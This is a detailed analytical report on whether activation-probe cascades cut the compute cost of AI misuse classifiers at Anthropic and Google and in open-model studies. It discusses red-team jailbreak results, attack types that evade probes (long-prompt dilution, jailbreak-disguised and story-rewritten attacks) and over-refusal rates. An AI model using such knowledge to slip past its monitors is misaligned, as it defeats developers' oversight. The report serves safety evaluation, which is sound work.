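| Escalation rate falls from about 10% to 5.5% | 6.4 | 3.5 | 1.8-fold |

The first row comes from the paper, and the other two are a reconstruction. The first-stage model accounted for about 77% of the text-only cascade's cost, so replacing it with something free leaves 27.8 × 0.23, or 6.4. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% then leaves 6.4 × 0.55, or 3.5, which matches the published figure. Together, the last two rows account for the 8-fold reduction that Anthropic reports between the two cascades.

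The probe's 8-fold reduction saved much less compute than the 5.4-fold reduction that preceded it, because there was less compute left to cut. The index fell by 122 points before the probe was introduced and by 24 points afterwards, so about five-sixths of the total reduction came before the probe.

The earlier 5.4-fold reduction came from at least two changes, the cascade and an updated second-stage classifier. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a 3-fold reduction to the updated classifier alone, which would leave 1.8-fold for the cascade. But by the cost formula, the cascade alone should give a 2.3-fold reduction, leaving about 2.3-fold for the classifier. Some of the gap may come from rounding, or from escalated exchanges being longer than average. By either calculation, newer models and software cut the system's cost by a factor of two to three without using activations.

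How much credit the probe deserves also depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. The probe cascade is 18 times cheaper than running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on everything, but Anthropic had a serious alternative in the text-only cascade. A different abstract of the same paper, on the website of the ICLR machine-learning conference, presents the text-only cascade as the production-grade system, with its 5.4-fold reduction, and describes probes only as something Cunningham and colleagues explored. The abstract in the published conference version has the 40-fold figure. The website abstract is presumably older, and it suggests that Anthropic would have been content to deploy the text-only cascade. The 8-fold figure is therefore the fairer measure of what the probe added.

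Even that figure isn't entirely due to the probe. The 4.3-fold part is, because the probe reuses the model's activations and so needs almost no extra compute. The 1.8-fold part is less certain. The probe was more accurate than the model it replaced, so it could escalate less traffic while catching the same attacks. But the text-only cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, while the probe cascade guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two models may attract different users and questions. Anthropic may also have set one cascade's threshold more cautiously than the other's. The paper doesn't report a test that changes only the first stage and keeps the traffic the same.

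### From an index of 3.5 to an overhead of 1%

In its announcement, Anthropic estimates that the system would add "roughly 1%" compute overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is close to the 0.8% implied by the system's index value of 3.5, if 100 corresponds to the 23.7% overhead of the first Constitutional Classifiers. On the same conversion, the exchange classifier would add 36% and the text-only cascade 6.6%, so the probe would have reduced overhead by about 6 percentage points.

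The conversion is rough because the 23.7% is based on list prices and the last-generation pair in the newer paper checks answers with a smaller model than the original used.

The percentage overhead also depends on the choice of Opus 4 as the baseline. The probe cascade ran on traffic for Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper, so the same classifier adds a larger percentage to its cost. The overhead on Sonnet 4.5 is therefore probably above 1%, though neither the paper nor the announcement gives a figure. The 8-fold reduction doesn't depend on the price of the guarded model, because it compares one safeguard with another.

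### Was the protection comparable?

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack each system, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe cascade and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a way to get answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives.

Cunningham and colleagues call these the strongest results of the four systems. The rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts is the lowest, but it rests on a single vulnerability. If the probe cascade were as easy to break as the text-only cascade, red-teamers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The counts of 2, 5 and 1 are too small to rank the exchange classifier and the two cascades.

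For a cost comparison, the probe cascade only needs to be about as strong as the text-only cascade. The data are consistent with that, but also with the probe cascade being weaker. With one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028 per thousand, roughly three times the rate measured for the text-only cascade. This interval is too narrow, because it treats attempts as independent, and a red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea.

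The evidence for exchange classification is better. The three systems that use it had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the last-generation pair. The red-teamers attacking the two cascades also had sample questions and grading criteria, which made their attacks more efficient.

The two cascades are the easiest to compare because they went through the same revised programme. They guard different models, however, and a model's own safety training stops some attacks. When the paper compares the exchange classifier with the last-generation pair, it argues that such differences matter little because the classifier largely determines the whole system's robustness.

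According to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the text-only cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A system with a clean record in the programme may therefore still have a universal jailbreak. The probe cascade's results also call for caution because it faced only about a third as many attempts as the text-only cascade.

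### Refusals on real traffic

The traffic figures for the probe cascade come from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The system processed real conversations and recorded which ones it would have refused, without acting on the result. This is good evidence for the escalation rate, and hence the cost, and clearly better than the fixed test sets of the 2025 study. But it can't show how people respond to being blocked, since some would rephrase and try again, and attackers would adapt.

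The sources differ on when the refusal rates were measured. In an appendix to the paper, they are from the first week after deployment, while Anthropic writes of "one month of deployment". The paper's main text is the most specific of the three, with dates and an explicit reference to shadow deployment.

The probe cascade refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which refused 0.38%. Compared with the paper's own version of the last-generation pair of classifiers, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, the drop is about 32%.

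The text-only cascade refused fewer requests than either, at 0.036%. Switching to a probe came with about 14 more refusals per 100,000 requests. The increase may reflect the probe's tendency to flag harmless science, or the fact that the systems were measured on different models in different months. It is small in absolute terms but counts against the saving, since a company with a million requests a day would refuse about 140 more of them.

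### Why the hundredfold figure is different

The hundredfold saving on the red-team test set has a different baseline from the 40-fold reduction. It compares a cascade with its own second stage, so none of it comes from newer models or better software. A saving that large requires an escalation rate of at most 1%, well below the 5.5% in production, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. A company might well choose a lower threshold in production than its test data suggest, because attackers will try things the test data don't contain, and each extra escalation costs little.

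### Probes in later Claude models

Anthropic has since extended its use of probes from weapons of mass destruction to hacking. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it introduced six probes to detect cyber misuse, according to Cyber Security News. The outlet reported that Anthropic might also block malicious traffic in real time. For Claude Mythos Preview, which only vetted partners could use, probes monitored three categories of cyber activity, according to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of part of that model's system card.

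The clearest evidence that probes are in live use comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, describes a cyber safeguard modelled on the constitutional classifiers. A probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious conversations to a separate classifier. The outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether a conversation is blocked. If it is, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5 on most interfaces.

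Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in turning software flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic's description of the safeguard gives no compute overhead, and there was no earlier version without a probe to compare it with. The safeguard therefore shows that Anthropic trusts the design, but it doesn't provide a second measurement of the saving.

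The same document mentions blocking classifiers for chemical and biological weapons on all recent frontier models, but doesn't specify whether a probe is the first stage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, likewise refers only to classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time.

The probe cascade's low refusal rate doesn't apply to Fable 5. After redeploying the model, Anthropic said it had given the cyber classifiers a larger "safety margin" than those of earlier models. The Fable 5 classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, including a large fraction of low-risk security work, to catch more of the dangerous ones. Tech Jack Solutions, citing early data from Anthropic, reports that fewer than 5% of sessions fall back to another model.

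That figure can't be compared directly with 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests, Fable 5 has classifiers for several other topics, and a fallback still gives the user an answer. But it shows that a safeguard can use very little compute and still noticeably inconvenience users. Much of that inconvenience depends on what a company chooses to restrict, which can change between releases. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic kept the restrictions on risky dual-use work but decided to allow the discovery of vulnerabilities in source code.

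The 40-fold figure also leaves out upkeep costs. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties covering three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. Each new generation needs training and testing before it can replace the last, whether or not its first stage is a probe.

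## Google's probes for Gemini: cheap to run, costly to make reliable

Google DeepMind published a study in the same month as Anthropic's production figures. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting when people ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes check only what the user sends, not Gemini's answers. They cost very little to run, but the simplest one missed nearly all such requests in very long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several software projects, so Google could hardly ignore this failure.

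### Attacks that look like ordinary work

Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A programmer may look for a vulnerability to fix it or to exploit it, and the code looks the same either way. One of the paper's examples of an attack is a question about how to carry out an SQL injection, a way to insert commands into a website's database, but a student on a security course might ask the same question. The harmless examples include a request to explain how attackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017 through a flaw in the Apache Struts software.

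Kramár and colleagues used nine kinds of prompt and deliberately kept some of them out of training:

| Kind of prompt | Training | Choosing the threshold | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, short | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless security questions, short | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary prompts, very long | no | no | yes |
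| Attacks, short | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | no | no | yes |

The training set had only 3,175 examples, none of them long. The ordinary prompts used for training came from one Google product, and those used for testing came from another. The researchers chose the threshold using ordinary prompts unrelated to programming, then tested it only on programming prompts. These differences make the test more realistic than holding back a random part of one dataset, because traffic after a launch rarely matches the training data.

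To make the long prompts, the researchers added openly licensed code to a short request. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came before the code, after it, or just before the last project in it.

### How the errors are weighted

The study combines the error rates on all nine test sets into one number, the test error:

test error = (50·F + 2·S + 5·M)/57

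F is the average false positive rate on the two sets of ordinary prompts, S is the average false positive rate on the two sets of harmless security prompts, and M is the average share of attacks missed across the five attack sets. False positives on ordinary prompts count most. The formula printed in the paper appears to weight each test set separately, but that would give Gemini 2.5 Flash a test error of 3.1% instead of the published 2.04%. Averaging within each of the three groups before weighting reproduces the published results.

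A test error of 2% does not mean that a classifier gets 2% of prompts wrong. A classifier that never raised a false alarm could miss a fifth of all attacks and still have a test error of 1.8%. One that never flagged anything would have a test error of 8.8%, a useful baseline for the worst results.

### Why averaging fails on long prompts

The simplest design the team tested was a mean probe, as in Anthropic's 2025 study. Dilution weakens such a probe far more in prompts this long. A 500-token request makes up less than 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt, so each token in the request would have to score 1,800 points more than the surrounding code to raise the average by 1.

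This probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long-prompt attacks, of which the probe would have caught two. Its overall test error was 6.18%, not far below the 8.8% error with no safeguard.

Anthropic's moving-average probe, which scores a prompt by its highest running average, avoided that problem but flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts. A probe for long inputs has to detect a short dangerous passage without triggering on every unusual token in a million-token prompt.

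### Attention, maximums and rolling means

The other designs first pass h_t, the activations at token t, through a small neural network:

y_t = MLP(h_t)

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in this study has two layers of 100 units, with a step between them that replaces negative numbers with zero.

An attention probe then computes a weighted average in which the probe itself decides how much each token counts:

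score = Σ_k [Σ_t exp(q_k·y_t)·(v_k·y_t) / Σ_t exp(q_k·y_t)]

The sum over k runs over several "heads", each with its own learned lists of weights q_k and v_k. The product q_k·y_t determines how much attention a token gets, and v_k·y_t is the score that token contributes. Probes of this kind existed before the Gemini study.

Attention helps in short prompts but can still dilute an attack in very long ones. Suppose a head gives each token of a 100-token attack 3,000 times the weight of a harmless token. The attack gets 99.7% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 25% in a 900,000-token prompt because there are so many more harmless tokens.

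In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks and raised no false alarms on the long harmless prompts. This contradicts their description of its weakness as too many false alarms on long inputs.

Their MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum:

score = Σ_k max_t (v_k·y_t)

Each head in the MultiMax probe uses only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text can't dilute the signal. But a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. If this happened to one token in a million, independently of the others, it would affect about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts. The probe missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them.

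The design that the researchers selected for further experiments is a compromise between averaging and taking a maximum. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head, this is

r_t = Σ_s exp(q·y_s)·(v·y_s) / Σ_s exp(q·y_s), with s running from t − 9 to t

score = the largest r_t in the prompt

The window stays the same length regardless of the prompt's length, so distant code can't dilute an attack. A single odd token also has less influence than in MultiMax, unless it receives nearly all the attention in its window. The selected ten-head probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts, although it was trained without any long prompts.

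The small neural network, the attention weights and the maximum make this probe nonlinear. On a model with the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, it would need about 1.1 million operations per token. That is roughly a hundred times as many as a linear probe on one layer, but still only about 0.002% of the computation needed to run the model.

### How the probe compares with Gemini

For comparison with the probes, the team prompted three versions of Gemini to classify the same inputs. The last column of the table is the unweighted average over the five attack sets, calculated from the published results.

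| Classifier | Test error | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks missed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.42% | 19.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 15.8% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 16.5% |
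| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.41% | 29.3% |
| Mean linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 58.8% |

The selected probe did somewhat worse than Flash and Pro and clearly better than Flash Lite. A variant that uses a maximum over single tokens at test time has a test error of 2.50% in Kramár and colleagues' table, which is better than only Flash Lite, although they write at one point that it outperforms all the language models. Elsewhere, they more fairly describe their best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro.

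The ranking also depends on how the metric weights different errors. In an earlier version, a missed attack counted one-fifth as much. With that weighting, the selected probe had a test error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Developers can adjust a probe's threshold to suit the metric they choose, while the prompted models only answered yes or no.

The researchers changed the weights because the old ones produced thresholds that let through too many attacks. The plain attention probe, for example, also scored 0.94% under the old weights, but it missed 92% of the long attacks.

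The test error is also sensitive to very few prompts. The selected probe's false positive rate on the 812 long ordinary prompts corresponds to ten false alarms, and Flash's to six. That difference of four false alarms accounts for more than a third of the gap between their test errors.

Given its false positive rates, the probe probably should not block users on its own. It wrongly flags 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, so it would block about 7,000 in every million. Anthropic's production cascade refused about 500 per million, although Anthropic measured that on its own traffic and for a different kind of misuse.

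### What a cheaper query is worth

Kramár and colleagues report that the selected probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language-model classifier. They also report that a cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower test error than Flash alone and costs about one-fiftieth as much to run.

As in Anthropic's 2025 study, a cascade can beat its own second stage, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. Suppose the developers sort all the prompts by probe score. The probe declares the lowest a prompts harmless and the highest b prompts harmful, and Flash decides the rest. The error is then

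E = E_Flash + L(a) + R(b)

E_Flash is the error when Flash decides every prompt. L(a) is the change in error when the probe decides the low-scoring prompts instead, and R(b) is the change when it decides the high-scoring ones. Either can be negative. To choose the two thresholds, the researchers start with Flash deciding every prompt, then hand prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range. At each step, they choose the end where saving a call to Flash adds the least error.

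Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers ignored the cost of the reasoning that Pro writes before it answers.

The size of the overall saving is less clear. The paper gives the escalation rate at the lowest-error setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in an appendix. If every prompt cost the same, a cascade that escalates 8% of prompts could be at most 12.5 times cheaper than Flash alone, and one that escalates 3% at most 33 times cheaper. A 50-fold saving would need an escalation rate of 2% or less.

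Flash costs far more on a million-token prompt than on a short question, so if the cascade mostly escalates short prompts, 8% of prompts could account for only 2% of the cost. Alternatively, the 50-fold figure may describe a cheaper setting that still does slightly better than Flash alone. Either way, the figure depends on the mix of prompts in the test set, and real traffic would give a different one.

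The evidence that the cascade beats Flash is also weak. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most settings. The probes' intervals mainly reflect how much the results would change if they were retrained, while the language models' intervals reflect only the limited number of test prompts. The researchers also chose the best cascade by trying thresholds on the test data, which they consider harmless because only one setting varies. A cautious reading is that the cascade performs about as well as Flash with much less computation.

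### What a reliable probe costs to develop

The price of a query doesn't include the work of finding a probe that doesn't fail on long prompts. Training the attention probe directly on long prompts worked well, with a test error of 2.38%, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, and the team had to build a special data-loading system. The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, came within 0.3 percentage points of that result, so the better design avoided most of this expense.

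Finding that design took many experiments. Training starts from random weights, and the "seed" that determines them can noticeably affect the finished probe. The researchers trained each design from 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on the validation data, which they also used to set the threshold. This lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though the median improvement was only 0.3 points. Changing the design reduced the error more, with a typical seed of the best design having a test error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean linear probe.

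The team also tried to automate the search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The best of the roughly 2,500 probe designs it generated and tested had a test error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's. AlphaEvolve also independently arrived at designs that resemble MultiMax, which is encouraging for the researchers' own solution.

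AlphaEvolve also needed a lot of supervision. When Kramár and colleagues used it to improve the prompts that generate test attacks, some of its early solutions crashed the servers with extremely long text, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. They changed the scoring and advise others to start with small runs and check for such failures before moving to larger ones.

Some of these costs are modest. The training set is small, the probe uses only one layer, and researchers can keep the activations on disk while they try different designs. Google's researchers trained the short-prompt probes on small machines and evaluated them on ordinary processors. Most of the spending on architecture search need not be repeated, because other developers can reuse the published designs.

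Other costs will recur. Each new Gemini model has different activations, which developers must record to retrain the probe, while a prompted classifier can often keep the same instructions. Experts must also label new types of attack as they appear. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, so a company still has to pay for other safeguards.

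### A deployment without a published bill

Kramár and colleagues say the paper's findings informed a successful deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They credit a separate Google team with adding the probes to the production system. They do not name the models or publish the escalation rate, refusal rate or compute overhead in production.

This only partly meets the first test for a saving, which is known prices at comparable protection. The study compares the costs of the probe and Flash on the same test data, and the cascade protects about as well as Flash. But the Flash baseline is a prompted version that checks every prompt, and the paper doesn't show that Google ran such a system or would have done so without probes. A smaller classifier fine-tuned for cyber misuse might have been a cheaper alternative, but the study didn't include one. The team did try eight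 other prompts for the Gemini classifiers, and none reduced both kinds of error.

This saving is easier to attribute to the probe than Anthropic's 40-fold reduction is, because the comparison keeps the second stage the same. The paper does not test a cascade with a small language model as its first stage. However, Flash Lite would be hard to justify there, since it had a higher test error than the selected probe and costs far more to run. None of the probe designs relies on a sparse autoencoder or a traced circuit.

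The study does not meet the condition that figures come from real traffic. Many of its ordinary prompts came from real users, with personal information removed, but the researchers chose the proportion of each prompt type and built the long prompts themselves. The paper has no equivalent of Anthropic's shadow deployment.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published two months before the probe paper, mentions neither probes nor the cost of the model's safeguards. The report assesses whether the model could contribute to severe harm. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, enough to reach a warning threshold but not the level at which the company expects severe harm. Google released it with precautionary safeguards that may include query filters, fine-tuning and filtering of inputs. A probe could be one of the input filters.

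Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card from July, reports stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, again without mentioning probes. Unjustified refusals in the company's automated tests rose by 0.25 percentage points from the previous Flash model, but the card doesn't link this to the new safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* uses the same general wording about strengthened mitigations. Google's (2026) update on its approach to responsible AI lists safety filters and conditional system instructions among the protections outside the model. Any of those filters might use a probe, but these descriptions are too general to show how much computation it would save.

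## Tests on open models: does the saving hold outside the companies?

Nobody outside Anthropic or Google can check their cost figures, because neither company shares its models' activations or its traffic. Researchers can still test probes on open models, which anyone can download and run. Their results support the claim that a probe that uses very little compute can match fairly large separate classifiers, at least on short conversations. But the saving depends on access to activations, which standard serving software doesn't provide.

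### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues generated their training data by asking GPT-4o for a range of high- and low-stakes situations, then for user messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. Simpler instructions had produced examples whose stakes could be guessed from particular words, so the team used a word-counting classifier to find and remove such examples. They also removed examples that GPT-4o classed as ambiguous.

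The test data consisted of 6,461 examples from six existing collections, including ordinary assistant chats, tool use, medical notes, statements about mental health and red-team prompts. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the team again dropped the ambiguous cases, which makes the test easier than classifying real traffic. Human annotators largely agreed with the labels, but the researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes.

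The team compared six ways of turning token activations into one score: the mean, the maximum, the last token, the highest rolling average and two kinds of weighted average. An attention probe did best on the development data. Like Google's, it uses one weighted sum to score each token and another to decide how much the token counts, but it has a single head and reads the activations directly. The plain mean did nearly as well, although it failed badly in Google's tests. The conversations in this study had at most about 4,000 tokens, so dilution was much less of a problem.

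McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with two kinds of separate classifier. They fine-tuned some Llama and Gemma models on the same synthetic data, and prompted others with two possible verdicts and measured which one the model assigned the higher probability. The probes' ordinary AUROC averaged above 0.91 over the six test sets, where 0.5 is chance. The probes beat the 1-billion-parameter models and both versions of Gemma-3-12B, but the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the largest prompted models did better.

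The fine-tuned Gemma did worse than the smaller fine-tuned Llama, possibly because the team hadn't found good training settings for it. The probes' win over Gemma is therefore weak evidence that they would beat a well-tuned 12-billion-parameter classifier. After extra training on examples from the test settings, the probes also beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but the fine-tuned classifiers did not get this extra training.

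The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also mistake prompts advocating "responsible money laundering" for harmless ones. A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

### From a millionfold saving to a threefold one

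The saving of six orders of magnitude is measured in arithmetic operations. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 billion operations per token, at two operations per parameter. McKenzie and colleagues give 16,384 for the attention probe, which is about 980,000 times fewer. The probe's two weighted sums should take 32,768 operations by their own counting rule, so the ratio is closer to 490,000, though the difference hardly matters in practice.

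McKenzie and colleagues' cascades saved far less. They typically matched a strong classifier at a third to a half of its cost. Each cascade ranks all conversations by probe score, sends those closest to the median to the second stage, and averages the two stages' scores.

That rule works better on the test data than it would on real traffic. When half the conversations are high-stakes, the median lies near the boundary between the two classes, but when few are, the median conversation is plainly low-stakes and the expensive classifier would be run on easy cases. An operator would need a fixed threshold instead. The researchers suggest that probes could work as first filters at false positive rates of 20% to 40%. If nearly all traffic is low-stakes, at least that share of it would be escalated, which limits the saving to fivefold at the 20% rate and 2.5-fold at the 40% rate.

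The baseline that used the most computation could also have used less. Llama-3.3-70B was both the monitored model and the best prompted classifier, but the computation estimate assumes that it reads every conversation a second time. McKenzie and colleagues note that an operator might instead add the question about stakes to the end of the original conversation, so the model would only have to process the question. With a 1,000-token conversation and a 50-token question, that would cut the extra computation by about 95% without a probe. They didn't test how this would affect accuracy.

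Training took little computing for either method, and not obviously less for probes than for fine-tuning. Training the probes took up to two hours on one A100 accelerator, with the activations already saved, while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took about two hours on one faster H100. Computing for the whole research project cost about $7,000, including failed experiments.

### Spending more computation on harder prompts

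A linear probe gives each activation its own weight, so it can't detect that two activations matter only in combination. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, added terms for such combinations. Their truncated polynomial classifier computes

P_n(z) = b + w·z + Σ_k Σ_r λ_kr·(u_kr·z)^k, with k from 2 to n and r from 1 to 64

Here z is the average of the prompt's activations at one layer, and the other letters stand for learned weights. The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe. Squaring a weighted sum produces products of two activations, and cubing it produces products of three. The researchers went up to n = 5.

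They trained the linear probe first, froze it, then trained each further term to improve on the terms before it, so the polynomial still works if an operator stops after any term. In the cascade version, the monitor converts the running total to a probability after each term and stops once that probability is close enough to 0 or 1, so only ambiguous prompts reach the higher terms.

This early stopping nearly matched the accuracy of the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters, on average, than the linear probe. But it would save very little money, because the full polynomial needs only roughly 2.8 million operations per prompt, about one twenty-thousandth of what Gemma 3 27B needs for a single token, so an operator could run all five terms every time.

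The more striking result comes from a comparison on WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many written to deceive safeguards. The probes used activations from Gemma 3 27B. The scores are F1, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and R is recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged).

| Classifier | Parameters | Trained on WildGuardMix for this test? | F1 |
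|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,377 | yes | 86.86 |
| Truncated polynomial | 1,381,889 | yes | 88.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | perhaps 8 billion | no | 86.63 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | perhaps 8 billion | no | 83.24 |
| o3-mini | unknown | no | 82.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.0 billion | no | 76.85 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.6 billion | no | 69.90 |

A linear probe with about 5,400 parameters did as well as GPT-4o mini and clearly better than two guard models, which are separate, ready-made classifiers for moderation. But Oldfield and colleagues point out that they did little to optimise the language models' instructions and that the models had no training on this kind of data. The sizes of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku are guesses based on press reports.

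A fairer comparison would be with a large classifier trained on the same data. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) lists an F1 of 88.9 on the same benchmark for one such classifier, the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard. That is slightly better than the polynomial probe and two points better than the linear one. The probes therefore come close to the best guard model here with a tiny fraction of the computation, but they don't outperform it.

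Meyoyan and Del Corro's probes on the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B support the same conclusion. A probe that used simple averaging scored 82.8, while a larger one with 35 million parameters, which learns how to combine all tokens and layers, scored 88.6. On ToxicChat, a different collection, the larger probe scored 72.9 and WildGuard scored 70.8. But the larger probe needs more computation than a linear probe. By the usual rule of thumb, it adds about 1% to the computation of a 3-billion-parameter model, the same share that Anthropic estimates for its entire production system.

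Probes can also raise many false alarms on new data. At its default threshold, Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 32.6% of those in a moderation dataset from OpenAI. They attribute this mainly to different labelling standards, because those datasets count some sexual or violent requests as harmless. An operator can adjust the threshold or retrain the probe, but needs examples labelled according to its own rules.

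### What the cheap detectors respond to

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) raises a more basic doubt. The paper audits detectors that check text against written rules, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The researchers built a probe from ten pairs of compliant and violating texts. Subtracting the average activations of the violating texts from those of the compliant ones gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new text's activations lie along it.

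On cases from 20 regulatory areas, the probe had an AUROC of 0.952. The AUROC was 0.955 both when the researchers deleted the rule from the text and when they replaced it with one from an unrelated area. The probe was evidently reacting to scenarios that sound like violations, without using the rule.

To rule out quirks of the data, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios. In one set, the first rule allows simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and institutional accounts below $5,000, and the second rule swaps those limits. One scenario describes a retail account with $2,500, and the other describes an institutional account with the same amount. Each scenario breaks one rule and satisfies the other, so the answer can't be determined from the rule or the scenario alone.

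The original probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on these cases, close to chance. So did the guard models, including one designed to read custom policies. Llama-3.1-8B also scored at chance when it had to answer in a single token, but it reached 0.849 when it could reason step by step. That last result comes from only 40 sets with one prompt, so it shows that the task can be solved but not how reliably.

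The separate classifiers failed in the same way, so the failure isn't specific to probes. It does limit which work a probe can take over. A cascade for rule-dependent decisions would need a second stage that reasons, and the probe might dismiss violations that don't sound like violations before they reach it.

The audit also found that reading activations isn't always necessary. When the researchers trained on ten collections and tested on an eleventh, the probe's average AUROC was 0.728, the same as that of a model that only counts words. Results on individual collections differed widely. With the regulatory cases held out, the probe scored 0.783 and the word counter 0.523, but the word counter was much better on legal questions. Counting words costs about as little as running a probe and works on any text, so an operator should try it before crediting a saving to activations.

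Sadhu and colleagues also show how easily a comparison can make guard models look bad. Qwen3Guard's F1 on the regulatory cases rose from 0.158 with its original threshold to 0.804 with a threshold set using ten pairs of examples. The model was the same, so most of the apparent failure came from calibration.

### Hooks, memory and data transfer

In the audit's cost comparison, scoring a case takes about 0 milliseconds with the probe and 31.9 milliseconds with Llama Guard 3. The probe's figure applies only if the monitored model has already processed the text and the operator has kept the relevant activations. It also leaves out the software hooks that capture activations, the memory that holds them and the time needed to move them. Sadhu and colleagues measured none of these and call the figure a lower bound.

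The probe's performance also depends on how the text is arranged. Its AUROC fell to 0.668 when the rule came after the case instead of before it, so activations from an ordinary conversation may not be suitable for the probe.

Standard serving software makes capturing activations awkward. *vLLM*, a widely used open program for running language models, does not by itself give access to important internal states, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes a plug-in that adds it. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured what such access costs when the software copies activations from the accelerator to the computer's main memory:

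- Ordinary hooks in PyTorch, the framework most open models use, added 34% to 60% to the running time with seven hooks per layer.
- The vLLM plug-in made users wait 10 to 15 times longer for the first token, even at one request per second.
- The researchers' own system added 0.4% to 6.8% in batch processing and about 6% on average in moderate live serving.

The ordinary methods are slow largely because the model pauses each time its activations are copied. They also prevent optimisations that let the accelerator replay a prepared sequence of operations. The new system copies activations into a separate buffer and moves them out while the model keeps running.

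These tests are more demanding than most safety monitoring because they export activations from every layer. At two bytes per number, Gemma 3 27B produces about 0.67 megabytes of layer activations per token, or 600 gigabytes for a 900,000-token prompt. A single layer produces about 10 gigabytes for the same prompt. A probe that runs on the accelerator can discard the activations as soon as it has updated its score. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a system that does this layer by layer for several monitors at once, although its monitors use sparse autoencoder features.

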